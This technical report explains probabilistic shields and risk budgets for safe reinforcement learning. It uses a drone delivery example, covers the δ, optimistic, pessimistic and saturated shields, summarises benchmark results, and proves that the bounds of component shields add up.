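# Combining probabilistic shields and dividing a risk tolerance among safety properties

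## What are a probabilistic shield and a risk budget?

A probabilistic shield is a runtime filter on an autonomous agent's actions, meant to keep the probability of violating a safety property low. The agent is usually trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A designer computes the shield beforehand from a model of the environment and a formal statement of what must not happen, and the shield takes no part in the learning. At every step, it checks the risk of the agent's options against a limit. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the guarantee depends on the model. A shield that keeps the agent out of states marked "collision" may still fail to prevent a crash if the camera doesn't recognise the obstacle.

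Most systems have several safety properties. If each property has its own shield, each shield needs its own limit, and together the limits must keep the system within the total risk that the operator accepts. A property's share of this total is its risk budget, and a division of the total into budgets is a risk allocation.

### A drone with three properties

In an illustrative example, a drone carries a parcel across a town in at most 20 time steps. It must not collide with anything, enter a closed zone, or run out of battery before it lands. The operator accepts a 3% probability, called the global tolerance, that a flight breaks at least one of these properties. At each step, wind pushes the drone off course with a probability of 5%, as in a demonstration by Könighofer and colleagues. The rest of the example, including its other figures, comes from no source.

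The usual model for such a system is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, the actions available in each state, and transition probabilities, where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The drone's state consists of its position, its charge and the positions of nearby aircraft. The history is the record of states and actions so far, and a policy is a rule for choosing an action, possibly at random, given the history. Many policies depend only on the current state, but a policy of flying through one narrow gap and avoiding all later ones needs the history. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) also include in the history the probabilities with which the policy chose its actions, which matters when the policy randomises.

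Once the policy and the starting state are fixed, each property has a violation probability: the probability that the run ever breaks it. The lowest value that any policy can achieve from a given state is the minimal violation probability of that state. With h steps left, it follows from the values with h − 1 steps left:

V(s, h) = min over a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · V(s′, h − 1)

The sum runs over all successor states s′. V equals 1 in every bad state, and V(s, 0) equals 0 in every other state. The time to compute the values grows linearly with the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon.

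At take-off, the drone can fly through a gap between two buildings or go around them. In the gap, there is a 95% chance that no gust pushes the drone off course, and the most careful onward flight then has a 1% chance of collision. There is a 5% chance that a gust pushes the drone towards a wall, and even the best recovery then fails 20% of the time. The route through the gap therefore has a collision risk of at least 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95% (own calculation). The route around the buildings has a risk of at least 1.2%. The minimal violation probability for collisions at take-off is therefore 1.2%, and no shield can reduce the risk below that.

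The limit of 20 steps also matters because a small risk that recurs at every step accumulates. A risk of 0.1% per step, independent from step to step, adds up to about 2% over 20 steps and 63% over 1,000 (own calculation). *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) notes that under mild assumptions the probability of staying safe over an infinite run is zero. Könighofer and colleagues suggest the mission time, the expected battery life or the duration of a safety procedure as natural horizons.

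An MDP treats everything outside the agent as chance. A stochastic game is the better model when another pilot may act on purpose. *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Dräger, Forejt and colleagues, 2015) uses a version in which every state belongs to either the controller or the environment. The state's owner chooses an action, which sets the probabilities of the next state. If one side owns no states, the game is an MDP. A controller strategy is sound in that paper only if the required property holds against every environment strategy. The minimal violation probability in a game is therefore the lowest one the controller can guarantee whatever the environment does.

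### From a temporal property to a bad state

The recursion above works only when the bad states are given, and some properties don't specify any. Suppose that a radio notice closes the zone and a later notice reopens it. Whether the drone's entry broke the rule then depends on which notice came last, as well as on the drone's position. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) covers such cases by defining a safety property as one where every run that violates it has a finite beginning after which no continuation can make the run acceptable again. The paper's example is a valve that has to stay open for at least three seconds each time it opens.

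A small automaton can track the part of the past that matters. The automaton for the zone has three states: open, closed and broken. A notice moves it between open and closed. An entry while it is in the closed state moves it to broken, and no transition leads out of broken.

The designer then forms the product of the model and the automaton. Its states are pairs (s, q) of a model state and an automaton state. Under action a, the probability of moving from (s, q) to (s′, q′) is P(s, a, s′) if the automaton moves from q to q′ on reading the label of s′ (for instance "closure notice" or "entry"), and 0 otherwise. *Foundations of probability-raising causality in Markov decision processes* (2022) gives such a construction for MDPs, and *Sequential Decision Making in Stochastic Games with Incomplete Preferences over Temporal Objectives* (2025) gives one for stochastic games. Because the automaton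 is deterministic, the product keeps the model's probabilities. The drone breaks the zone rule exactly when the run reaches a pair whose automaton state is "broken", so checking the rule is now a reachability question that the recursion can answer.

Collisions and the battery need less, because a crash or a charge of zero in flight is already visible in the state. The designer only has to ensure that a run cannot leave that state. If it can, one extra yes-or-no variable recording any earlier violation is enough, as Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*. Either way, the last state of a run shows whether the whole run was safe. A component shield, which is built for one property and run together with shields for others, needs only the automaton of its own property.

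### The classical shield and its limits

The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues does not use probabilities. They build a game from a safety automaton and a coarse abstraction of the environment that lists the possible outcomes but not how likely each one is. In this game, the environment may choose any possible outcome. A backward search finds the dangerous states, starting with the bad states. It then adds every state in which the environment can respond to any action of the agent by moving to a state already in the dangerous set, and repeats this until there are no more states to add. The remaining states form the winning region. The shield permits exactly those actions that keep the run inside this region whatever the environment does.

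A shield is useful because it accounts for what could happen after an action. In one example, a tank holds 100 litres, the inflow can reach 2 litres per second, and the valve must hold each setting for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank contains more than 93 litres, because six more litres could arrive before the valve may close again.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield is correct, meaning that no run violates the specification as long as the environment behaves as the abstraction allows. They also prove that it interferes minimally, blocking an action only if taking it would make it impossible to rule out a later violation. Heck and colleagues extend the idea to MDPs by allowing only actions that leave the minimal violation probability unchanged. Such a shield permits only the safest actions, so it permits no risk at all where the minimum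 is zero. At take-off, the drone would have to fly around the buildings, because flying through the gap would raise its collision risk from 1.2% to 1.95%.

However, this rule treats a one-in-a-billion accident the same as a likely one. If gusts are independent, ten in a row have a probability of about one in ten trillion (own calculation). Yet if those gusts could drive the drone into a wall, the rule forbids the action that exposes the drone to them, just as it forbids flying straight at the wall. In a windy town, almost every useful move carries some risk like this. Heck and colleagues conclude that the classical shield may block most actions, even though no correct shield for absolute safety could be more permissive. The shield can also fail to exist. For example, no action guarantees safety from a starting state where the lowest achievable risk is 1.2%.

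In a demonstration by Könighofer and colleagues, a drone had to deliver a package between buildings within a horizon of 20 steps, with shields that tolerated a risk of 0, 3% or 5% after each action. With a threshold of zero, the drone learned to circle the building and ended with a lower reward. With 3% or 5%, it took the passage between the buildings, staying slightly farther from the walls than an unshielded drone. It also learned faster and earned more reward than either the unshielded drone or the zero-risk one, although violations during training rose with the threshold. This is only one small grid world, but it shows why designers want to be able to set a risk threshold between allowing no risk and using no shield.

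*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a shield with adjustable strictness. It assigns each action a value, the minimal probability of a violation after that action is taken. The shield allows an action if δ times its value does not exceed the lowest value among the available actions, where δ is between 0 and 1 and a higher δ is stricter. For the drone, δ = 0.5 allows the gap, since 0.5 × 1.95% is about 0.98%, which is below 1.2%, while δ = 0.8 blocks it, since 0.8 × 1.95% is 1.56% (own calculation). Such shields compare actions one decision at a time, and they do not in general keep the risk of a whole run below a chosen bound.

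### Filtering, overriding and permissiveness

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. In what Alshiekh and colleagues call preemptive shielding, the shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from. In post-posed shielding, the agent chooses freely, and the shield either allows the action or executes a fallback. Preemptive shielding suits learning algorithms that accept a mask of forbidden actions. Post-posed shielding suits an existing policy that cannot be changed, because the agent needs no information about the shield. The weak point of post-posed shielding is the fallback action. Könighofer and colleagues mention braking, landing or the safest available action as fallbacks, and some learning agents supply a ranking of actions, from which the shield can take the best acceptable one.

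Overriding and filtering shields are interchangeable in terms of which choices they allow. Heck and colleagues convert an overriding shield into a filtering one by listing every choice it would leave unchanged, and convert a filtering shield into an overriding one by adding a rule for the fallback.

A shield's permissiveness is how much it leaves unblocked. Heck and colleagues measure it by the set of policies that the shield never alters. This measure is exact, but it often cannot rank two shields. For example, one shield may allow the gap and forbid low flying while another does the reverse, so neither set contains the other. Dräger and colleagues instead assign a penalty to each blocked action and add up the penalties. This makes any two controllers comparable, but someone has to decide how large each penalty should be. In their example, a robot must reach its goal in at most five moves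 on average. The best fixed strategy needs 3.5, so the controller can leave two directions open at the start and still meet the limit. A cruder measure is the share of actions that the shield allows, which is easy to compute from a log.

### Three requirements that look alike

"At most 3% risk" can mean different things. Let C, Z and B be the events that a flight breaks the collision, zone and battery properties, respectively.

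| What has a bound | Condition |
|---|---|
| Each property, over the whole flight | P(C) ≤ e1, P(Z) ≤ e2, P(B) ≤ e3 |
| Breaking any property, over the whole flight | P(C or Z or B) ≤ 3% |
| Each time step | P(some violation at step t) ≤ d, for every t |

The global tolerance is the condition in the middle row, and a bound of 3% in either of the other rows does not guarantee it. If each property is violated on at most 3% of flights and no two violations fall on the same flight, up to 9% of flights go wrong. If the probability of a violation is at most 3% at each step and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one violation over 20 steps can reach 46% (own calculations). Meeting the global tolerance does guarantee the other two bounds. If a flight has at most a 3% probability of violating at least one property, the probability of violating any given property, or of failing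 at any given step, is also at most 3%.

The same confusion occurs in control engineering. *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* (Wang and Gros, 2022) distinguishes a bound on one constraint at one time, a bound on all constraints at one time, and a mission-wide bound on all constraints at all times. For the drone, the mission-wide bound covers 3 × 20 = 60 individual conditions. Wang and Gros warn that "joint chance constraint" is used for several of these bounds, and they avoid the term. In this report, it means a requirement that several conditions all hold together with at least a stated probability. The global tolerance is a joint chance constraint over all three properties and all 20 steps.

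A tolerance also permits deliberate failures, not only accidents. Schmid and colleagues describe a delivery robot that has to reach its target safely with a probability of at least 60% while saving energy. The standard optimal policy sometimes deliberately abandons the delivery, because a failed run uses little energy. An operator who grants a 3% tolerance should therefore expect an agent that minimises resource use to use the full 3% if failing takes few resources, and should only grant a failure rate that is acceptable in practice.

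### The union bound and the choice of budgets

Separate budgets connect to the global tolerance through the union bound, also known as Boole's inequality:

P(C or Z or B) ≤ P(C) + P(Z) + P(B)

On every run, the indicator of "C or Z or B" (1 if the event happens, 0 if not) is at most the sum of the indicators of C, Z and B, so taking expectations gives the inequality. The events need not be independent, but all three probabilities must belong to the same policy in the same model. For the drone, this is the policy that results when all three shields are running.

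The inequality also applies across time. *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization for Non-linear Systems with Unknown Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) uses it to replace one constraint on a whole trajectory with separate constraints for each step. Dividing a 3% risk equally over 20 steps would allow 0.15% per step. The sum of the per-step risks can be higher than the true risk but never lower, so it is a safe basis for a budget.

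The designer of the drone thus has to choose e1 for collisions, e2 for the zone and e3 for the battery so that

e1 + e2 + e3 ≤ 3%.

Each property's budget must be at least its minimal violation probability. Giving each property 1% is therefore impossible, since the minimal collision risk at take-off is already 1.2%. Suppose that the minimum is 0.1% for the zone and 0.4% for the battery. The three minima then add up to 1.7%, which leaves 1.3 percentage points to distribute (own calculation). Covering the minima is necessary but not sufficient, because each minimum may require a different policy. For example, the detour that lowers the collision risk drains the battery.

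How the rest is divided affects what the drone may do. If e1 = 1.5%, a collision shield that keeps its bound cannot let the drone always choose the gap, because that choice carries a collision risk of at least 1.95%. If e1 = 2%, the shield can allow it, provided that the drone flies almost as carefully as possible afterwards. However, this leaves only 1% for the zone and the battery together, and their minimum risks already add up to 0.5%.

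## When does a single shield keep its own violation bound?

The inequality e1 + e2 + e3 ≤ 3% limits the drone's risk only if each component shield keeps the probability of violating its own property within its budget. If the collision shield has a budget of 2% but lets some policies crash on 5% of flights, the drone's risk can exceed 3% even though the budgets add up to 3%. The designer usually doesn't know in advance what the agent will learn, so a budget has to hold for every policy the agent could follow, which the δ-shield does not guarantee.

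### Comparing risks within one state

In symbols, the δ-shield of Jansen and colleagues allows action a in state s if

δ · Q(s, a) ≤ V(s),

where V(s) is the minimal violation probability and Q(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · V(s′) is the action's value. With δ = 0.5, an action may at most double the minimal risk. With δ = 1, only the safest actions remain, and with δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. A lookup table holds the values, so an operator can change δ during operation without computing them again.

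Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, chose a relative comparison because in some states every action is risky, and a fixed limit could block all of them. Under the relative rule, the safest action is always allowed. However, Q(s, a) is the risk of taking a and then behaving as safely as possible, and the shield does not force the agent to do that. Jansen and colleagues warn that a sequence of bad choices may violate the property with high probability.

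The δ-shield can still be useful in practice. In the same paper, an agent learned the arcade game Pac-Man, in which it has to collect every dot in a maze before a ghost catches it. Over 300 training games against one ghost, the agent won 84% with the shield and 4% without it. Against two ghosts, it won 40% and 4%, and against three ghosts, 7% and 1%. Against four ghosts in a larger maze, it never won, with or without the shield. The shield computed risk over only the next ten steps, too few to keep several ghosts from encircling the agent. Because a game lasts much longer than that, the computed risk is also not a bound for the whole game.

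### How small risks accumulate

Heck and colleagues show the problem with a model that has two decisions. In each of the states s0 and s1, the agent can either move on without any risk or take a risky action that fails with a probability of 0.1. After that, it reaches a state s2 where it fails with a probability of 0.1 whatever it does. There are four combinations:

| Action in s0 | Action in s1 | Violation probability |
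|---|---|---|
| Free of risk | Free of risk | 0.1 |
| Risky | Free of risk | 0.19 |
| Free of risk | Risky | 0.19 |
| Risky | Risky | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.19 = 0.271 |

If the tolerance is 0.1, the agent must avoid both risky actions. But in each state the risky action has a value of 0.19 and the minimum is 0.1, so any δ-shield with δ up to about 0.52 allows it (own calculation). An agent that takes both risky actions fails with probability 0.271.

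If the tolerance is 0.2, the agent may take one risky action but not two, so whether the risky action in s1 is acceptable depends on what the agent did in s0. A δ-shield can't express this rule because its decisions depend only on the current state.

The excess can grow quickly with the number of decisions. Let W(s, h) be the highest violation probability that any policy can reach through the δ-shield with h steps left. Then

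W(s, h) ≤ V(s, h) / δ^h.

The bound follows by induction (own derivation). If it holds for h − 1 steps, the risk after an allowed action is at most Q(s, a) / δ^(h−1). The shield ensures that Q(s, a) is at most V(s, h) / δ, so the risk over h steps is at most V(s, h) / δ^h. For the drone's 20 steps and δ = 0.5, the bound is about one million times the minimum risk, which makes it useless. To guarantee that the collision risk stays within a 2% budget when the minimum is 1.2%, the designer would need a δ of about 0.975, and a shield with that δ blocks the gap.

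A shield can instead limit the difference between an action's value and the minimum. If every action may add at most d, the same argument gives W(s, h) ≤ V(s, h) + h · d (own derivation). The drone's collision budget then allows d = (2% − 1.2%) / 20 = 0.04 percentage points per step. This guarantee is valid but stricter than necessary. The shield blocks flying through the gap, which adds 0.75 points, even though a drone that does so once and flies carefully afterwards stays at 1.95%, within the 2% budget.

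A fixed threshold on Q(s, a) doesn't solve the problem either. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with four steps and a tolerance of 0.1, where a risky action has a 0.1 probability of failure each time and the other action has no risk. The agent can take the risky action once without exceeding the tolerance. A shield that checks only whether the tolerance is still achievable from the current state allows it every time, and an agent that always takes it fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34% (own calculation). A shield can instead allow the risky action only if the agent has not taken it before.

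Jansen and colleagues also considered a more cautious test, which assumes the riskiest possible behaviour after the action instead of the safest. If this worst-case value is below a limit, the risk stays below that limit whatever the agent does afterwards. They warn that such a shield may be too restrictive or leave the agent with no allowed action. In the two-decision model with a limit of 0.15, for example, both actions in s0 fail because their worst-case values are 0.271 and 0.19. Yet the safest policy has a risk of only 0.1 (own calculation).

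The designer can compute the true worst-case violation probability for any shield that filters single actions by state. The recursion is the same as for V, except that it takes the maximum over the allowed actions instead of the minimum over all actions. If the result at take-off is within the budget, the shield keeps its bound for every policy. The calculation takes about as long as computing V.

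### Strong safety and strong permissiveness

Heck and colleagues state what a shield should ideally achieve. They call a policy safe if its violation probability from the starting state is at most a threshold ν, which for a component shield is its risk budget. They then define two guarantees:

- **Strong safety:** whatever policy the agent follows, the policy that results after shielding is safe.
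- **Strong permissiveness:** the shield never changes a choice of a safe policy.

For ν = 0, strong safety and strong permissiveness are the correctness and minimal interference of Alshiekh and colleagues, and the classical shield has both. Keeping to a risk budget requires only strong safety, but a shield without strong permissiveness sometimes blocks an agent that would have kept to its budget anyway.

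For thresholds strictly between 0 and 1, Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can have both guarantees in every MDP. Their counterexample has five states and a threshold of 0.5. The only action in the start state s0 leads to s1 or s2 with probability 0.5 each. In each of these, the agent can choose a safe action, which leads to a good end state, or a risky one, which leads to the bad state with certainty. A policy that takes the risky action in only one of the two states has a violation probability of 0.5 and is therefore safe, but taking it in both raises the probability to 1.

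The proof goes as follows:

1. Assume that a shield has both guarantees, and consider an agent whose policy is risky in both s1 and s2. This policy is unsafe, so by strong safety the shield must change its choice in at least one of these states. It can't change anything in s0, where there is only one action.
2. Suppose that the shield changes the choice in s1. Now consider a second policy that is risky in s1 and safe in s2. When a run reaches s1, the history and the proposed choice are the same as before, so the shield makes the same change. But the second policy is safe, so this contradicts strong permissiveness.
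3. Suppose instead that the shield leaves the choice in s1 alone. It must then change the choice in s2. A third policy that is safe in s1 and risky in s2 presents the shield with the same history and the same choice in s2, so the shield changes this safe policy too. This is again a contradiction.

A single run visits either s1 or s2, never both. Whether the risky action in s1 is acceptable depends on what the agent would have done in s2, which the shield can't observe. With a threshold of zero, this dependence disappears because the risky action in s1 is unacceptable whatever the agent would do in s2.

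Heck and colleagues extend the proof to every threshold between 0 and 1 by adjusting the probabilities. In an example that is not from their paper, with a tolerance of 3%, the start state could lead to the bad state, s1 and s2 with a probability of 1.5% each, and otherwise to the good state. A risky choice in either s1 or s2 then makes the total probability of reaching the bad state exactly 3%, and risky choices in both make it 4.5%.

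The theorem applies to shields that work for any agent and use only information from the current run. A designer who has the agent's complete policy could compute its violation probability and accept or reject the policy as a whole. This check is of little use while the agent is still learning, because its policy keeps changing.

### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

No shield can have both strong guarantees, so Heck and colleagues build one shield for each. Both shields use a running total of the risk along the current run.

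In step k of a history h, let s_k be the state, d_k the agent's choice there (possibly a random mixture of actions), and Pr(h_k) the probability of getting to that point, given the earlier choices. V_min is the minimal violation probability, written V above, and V_max is the highest one that any policy can reach from a state. Q_min(s, d) and Q_max(s, d) are the corresponding values after choice d. The incurred risk measures how much riskier the choices have been than the safest ones:

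irisk = Σ Pr(h_k) · (Q_min(s_k, d_k) − V_min(s_k))

The incurred safety measures how much safer they have been than the riskiest ones:

isafety = Σ Pr(h_k) · (V_max(s_k) − Q_max(s_k, d_k))

Both sums run over all steps so far, including the choice the agent is now proposing. The factor Pr(h_k) is there because a risk taken in a rare situation adds little to the violation probability of the whole run.

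The optimistic shield allows a choice if

irisk ≤ ν − V_min(s0).

The right-hand side is the part of the threshold that remains after the unavoidable risk. The pessimistic shield allows a choice if

isafety ≥ V_max(s0) − ν.

Here, the right-hand side is the amount by which the riskiest policy exceeds the threshold. When either shield blocks a choice, it restricts the agent to the safest actions for that step.

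In the two-decision model with a threshold of 0.2, V_min(s0) is 0.1 and V_max(s0) is 0.271. Heck and colleagues consider an agent that tosses a fair coin in s0 between the risky action and the one free of risk. Its incurred risk is

(0.5 × 0.19 + 0.5 × 0.1) − 0.1 = 0.045.

The optimistic shield allows up to 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so it permits the coin toss. The incurred safety is

0.271 − (0.5 × 0.271 + 0.5 × 0.19) = 0.0405.

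The pessimistic shield requires at least 0.271 − 0.2 = 0.071, so it blocks the same choice.

The two shields also differ when the agent chooses an action with certainty (own calculations). The optimistic shield permits the risky action in s0, which incurs a risk of 0.09. Taking the risky action in s1 as well would add 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081 and bring the total to 0.171, so the shield blocks it. The pessimistic shield blocks the risky action in s0 because it adds no incurred safety. The risk-free action adds 0.081, which is more than 0.071, so the shield then permits the risky action in s1.

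The optimistic shield has strong permissiveness. Heck and colleagues prove that a policy's incurred risk never exceeds its violation probability minus the minimum violation probability. For a safe policy, this difference is at most ν − V_min(s0), so the shield never interferes. However, the shield lacks strong safety. It has only weak safety, which means that at every point of a run, some safe policy would have made the same choices so far. This doesn't bound the violation probability of the policy the agent actually follows. In the five-state model, the risky action has an incurred risk of 0.5 in both s1 and s2. The shield allows it in both states, and the violation probability is 1.

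The same thing can happen to the drone (own calculation). With a collision budget of 2%, the optimistic shield allows an incurred risk of 0.8 percentage points. Flying through the gap uses 0.75 points and leaves 0.05. The drone can use this remainder for another risky move on flights without a gust and use it again on flights with one, because the running total covers only the current run. The collision probability can therefore reach 1.2% + 0.75% + 0.05% + 0.05% = 2.05%. Every later random event is another opportunity to use whatever remains more than once.

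The pessimistic shield has strong safety because it permits only the safest actions until the policy's incurred safety reaches V_max(s0) − ν. Incurred safety never exceeds V_max(s0) minus the policy's violation probability, so a policy that reaches this threshold has a violation probability of at most ν. The shield has weak rather than strong permissiveness. It interferes only if some unsafe policy would have made the same choices so far, which is often the case early in a run. In the five-state model, the shield never permits a risky action.

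The δ-shield lacks even the weak guarantees. For every δ and ν strictly between 0 and 1, Heck and colleagues construct one MDP in which it breaks weak safety and another in which it breaks weak permissiveness. To illustrate with figures that are not from the paper, let δ = 0.5 and the threshold be 3%. If the safest action has a risk of 3% and another has 4%, the shield allows the second, although no later behaviour can bring the risk back to 3%. If the safest action has no risk and the riskiest has 3%, every policy is safe, yet the shield blocks the riskier action because its limit is a multiple of the lowest risk, which here is zero.

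### Saturated shields

Some shields between the optimistic and the pessimistic shield keep strong safety and allow as much as possible. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield saturated if no other safe shield allows every policy it allows and at least one more.

In the five-state model, there is a saturated shield for every number p between 0 and 1. It permits the risky action in s1 with a probability of at most p, and in s2 with a probability of at most 1 − p. The worst policy that it allows has a violation probability of

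0.5 × p + 0.5 × (1 − p) = 0.5,

which is exactly the threshold. Raising either limit would break strong safety. A shield with p = 0.3 is stricter in s1 and more lenient in s2 than one with p = 0.7, so neither allows everything that the other does. There are infinitely many such shields, and strong safety gives no reason to prefer one of them. The number p divides a single property's budget between two possible courses of events, much as e1, e2 and e3 divide the global tolerance among properties. The best choice depends on where a risky action is most useful to the agent.

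Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield exists for every MDP and threshold. Every saturated shield allows at least as many policies as the pessimistic shield. For models with cycles, the proof gives no way of computing the shield. A model without cycles can be unfolded into one state per history and solved by linear programming. This covers the drone, since its flight ends after 20 steps, but the number of histories can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

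### Building a safe shield from a log

A more practical method starts with a record of what an agent has tried to do. The offline construction of Heck and colleagues takes a log of histories and proposed choices, and extends a strict shield one entry at a time:

1. The construction starts with the classical shield, which permits only the safest actions.
2. It takes the next entry from the log and provisionally allows this choice after this history, together with the earlier choices needed to get there.
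3. It computes the highest violation probability of any policy that the extended shield allows. At each history in the shield, the calculation uses the riskiest permitted choice. Everywhere else, it uses the minimal violation probability, because only the safest actions are available there.
4. If the result is at most ν, the new entry stays. Otherwise, the construction discards it and continues with the next one.

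Each intermediate shield has strong safety, because step 3 checks the worst case over the entire tree of possible runs. For every entry in the log, the final shield makes the same decision as some saturated shield.

The order of the log entries determines which saturated shield the construction produces. In the five-state model, if the risky choice in s1 comes first, the construction accepts it and must then reject the risky choice in s2. If the choice in s2 comes first, the construction accepts that one and must reject the one in s1. A useless risk early in the log can use up the risk budget and leave too little for a useful action later. Heck and colleagues suggest filtering the log with another shield first.

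An online version needs no log at the start. After each episode, it rebuilds the shield using the choices the agent has just proposed. The shield therefore blocks a risky choice the first time but may allow it from the next episode on. Updates must wait until the episode ends, because changing the shield during a run can break the bound.

A memoryless shield permits the same choices in a state regardless of how the run got there. It learns faster from a log, since one entry covers every history that ends in the same state. But it can't base its permission for a risky action on whether the agent was careful earlier.

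### Experiments

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on four models. The smallest, "corridor", is a grid of 15 states with slippery cells and a pit. In a power-management model with 797 states, the agent serves as many requests as possible before its battery runs out. The other two models, with 1,859 and about 87,000 states, are drone deliveries with obstacles and a zone where collisions are possible. Each model had three agents: a greedy one that ignored safety, a timid one trained to prefer safe choices, and one that chose actions at random. The thresholds were 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 for the corridor and 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2 for the other models, which gives 36 combinations of model, agent and threshold. The offline shields used a log of one million steps.

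The table shows results for the greedy agent with a threshold of 0.2. Each cell gives the violation probability, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed. The additive δ-shield limits the difference in risk rather than the ratio.

| Model | No shield | Classical | Additive δ-shield | Offline | Memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.125 | 0; 2.0% | 0.125; 73.5% | 0.125; 96.8% | 0.125; 73.5% |
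| Power management | 0.479 | 0; 77.1% | 0.479; about 100% | 0.097; 90.8% | 0.155; 92.4% |
| Small drone model | 0.240 | 0; 20.7% | 0.240; about 100% | 0.200; 65.6% | 0.054; 23.9% |
| Large drone model | 0.912 | 0; 16.0% | 0.139; 91.5% | 0.200; 74.3% | 0; 16.0% |

In the small drone model, the additive δ-shield blocked almost nothing, and the risk stayed at 0.240, the same as without a shield. With the offline shield, the risk was equal to the threshold of 0.200, and the shield allowed more than three times as many choices as the classical shield. The memoryless shield allowed barely more choices than the classical one, so most of the increase here came from using the history.

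The additive δ-shield exceeded the threshold in 12 of the 36 combinations (own count from the paper's results). In the large drone model, it happened to stay below 0.2 and was more permissive than the offline shield, but the designer could learn this only by computing the risk for that agent. The original δ-shield, which limits the ratio, behaved like the classical shield in every model because each had a starting state with a minimal violation probability of zero. The drone in the running example has a minimum of 1.2%, so limiting the ratio would allow it some risk.

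In these benchmarks, the optimistic shield was too lenient to support a budget. It allowed practically every choice of the random agent in the corridor, and the resulting violation probability was about 0.73, even with a threshold of 0.05. The pessimistic shield was too strict to use a budget, since it allowed about as little as the classical shield in every model.

The gains from the offline shield were uneven. It raised the share of allowed choices over the classical shield's by more than ten percentage points in 10 of the 36 combinations, and by less than one point in 15 (own count). With the greedy agent in the small drone model, the share rose only from 20.7% to 21.8% at a threshold of 0.01, and to 25.9% at 0.05. With the timid agent in the power-management model, the share stayed at 98.1% for every threshold because there was little left to allow. With the random agent in the small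 drone model, it stayed at 72.2%, while the memoryless shield reached 81.2% at a threshold of 0.2. A random agent seldom repeats a long history, which probably explains why a log of its past runs helped so little in new ones.

Heck and colleagues measured the online and optimistic shields by simulation and most others by exact calculation, so their figures are not fully comparable. In the power-management model, the optimistic shield blocked almost none of the greedy agent's choices, yet the simulated risk was about 0.165, compared with an exact 0.479 without a shield. This is probably because simulated episodes ended after 50 steps. The online shield's measured risk of 0.062 in this model may be too low for the same reason, although its guarantee doesn't depend on the measurement. In the small drone model, the online shield allowed 53.8% of the greedy agent's choices at a threshold of 0.2,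 compared with 65.6% for the offline shield.

The shields needed modest computing resources at this scale. The online shield was the slowest, but it handled about 700 decisions per second in the small drone model, compared with 2,700 for the classical shield. No shield needed more than 500 megabytes of additional memory. Episode length had the greatest effect on speed. When it rose from 10 to 200 steps, the online shield in the small drone model slowed from about 2,200 decisions per second to about 300.

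## Do the bounds of separate shields add up when the shields run together?

The drone has one controller and three component shields, which all check the same proposed action. Suppose each shield meets its own bound when it runs alone. When the shields run together, one may replace an action that another has allowed, so the designer has to verify that all three bounds still hold.

### The additive theorem

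Let A_i(h) be the set of choices that shield i allows after history h, and let e_i be the shield's risk budget. A policy stays within shield i if every choice it makes lies in A_i(h). The theorem has two assumptions:

1. Every policy that stays within shield i breaks property i with a probability of at most e_i.
2. After every history that jointly allowed choices can produce, at least one choice lies in all the sets A_1(h), …, A_n(h).

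Then there is a policy that stays within all n shields, and every such policy satisfies

P(the run breaks at least one property) ≤ e_1 + e_2 + … + e_n.

The proof is short (own derivation). By the second assumption, a policy can pick a jointly allowed choice at every step, so a policy within all the shields exists. Any such policy stays within shield 1, so it breaks property 1 with probability at most e_1, and the same reasoning applies to every other property. All n probabilities belong to the same policy in the same model, so the union bound gives the result.

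The inequality depends only on the first assumption. But without the second, there may be no policy that stays within all the shields, in which case the theorem guarantees nothing about what the drone does.

A shield with strong safety meets the first assumption, because shielding doesn't change a policy that already stays within the shield. The optimistic shield and the δ-shield can't supply a budget e_i this way.

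Each shield must base its decisions on what the drone has done, which can differ from what the agent proposed. Heck and colleagues build this into their definition, where the history contains the choices that remain after shielding. Suppose the collision budget is 2%, the agent proposes the route around the buildings, and the battery shield replaces it with the gap. The drone has added 0.75 percentage points to its minimal collision risk of 1.2%. If the collision shield records the agent's proposal instead, it still counts 0.8 points as available and may allow a later move that uses them. The collision risk could then reach 1.2% + 0.75% + 0.8% = 2.75% (own calculation).

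The first assumption must also hold in the model of the whole system. A designer may compute the collision shield on a small model that leaves out the battery charge. The bound carries over if the small model gives the right transition probabilities at every charge level (own derivation). The proof is by induction on the number of steps left. With no steps left, the risk in both models is 1 if the drone has crashed and 0 otherwise. If the bound holds with n steps left, it also holds with n + 1, because an allowed action leads to the same collision-relevant states with the same probabilities in both models. The bound can fail if a low charge weakens the motors, because gusts then push the drone further off course than the small model predicts.

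### Opponents who choose on purpose

If another pilot may act deliberately, the model is a stochastic game, and the first assumption becomes that every controller strategy within shield i breaks property i with probability at most e_i against every opponent strategy. Any controller strategy within all the shields then breaks at least one property with probability at most e_1 + … + e_n against every opponent strategy. Once one strategy is fixed for each side, the game becomes a process governed by chance alone, and the union bound applies as before (own derivation).

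A permissive controller like those Dräger and colleagues compute can serve as a component shield because it is sound against every environment strategy. A shield that models the other pilot as random cannot, because its bound covers only one strategy for that pilot. If the collision shield assumes that other aircraft keep to the right and the zone shield assumes that notices arrive two steps ahead, the sum of their bounds holds only when both assumptions are true.

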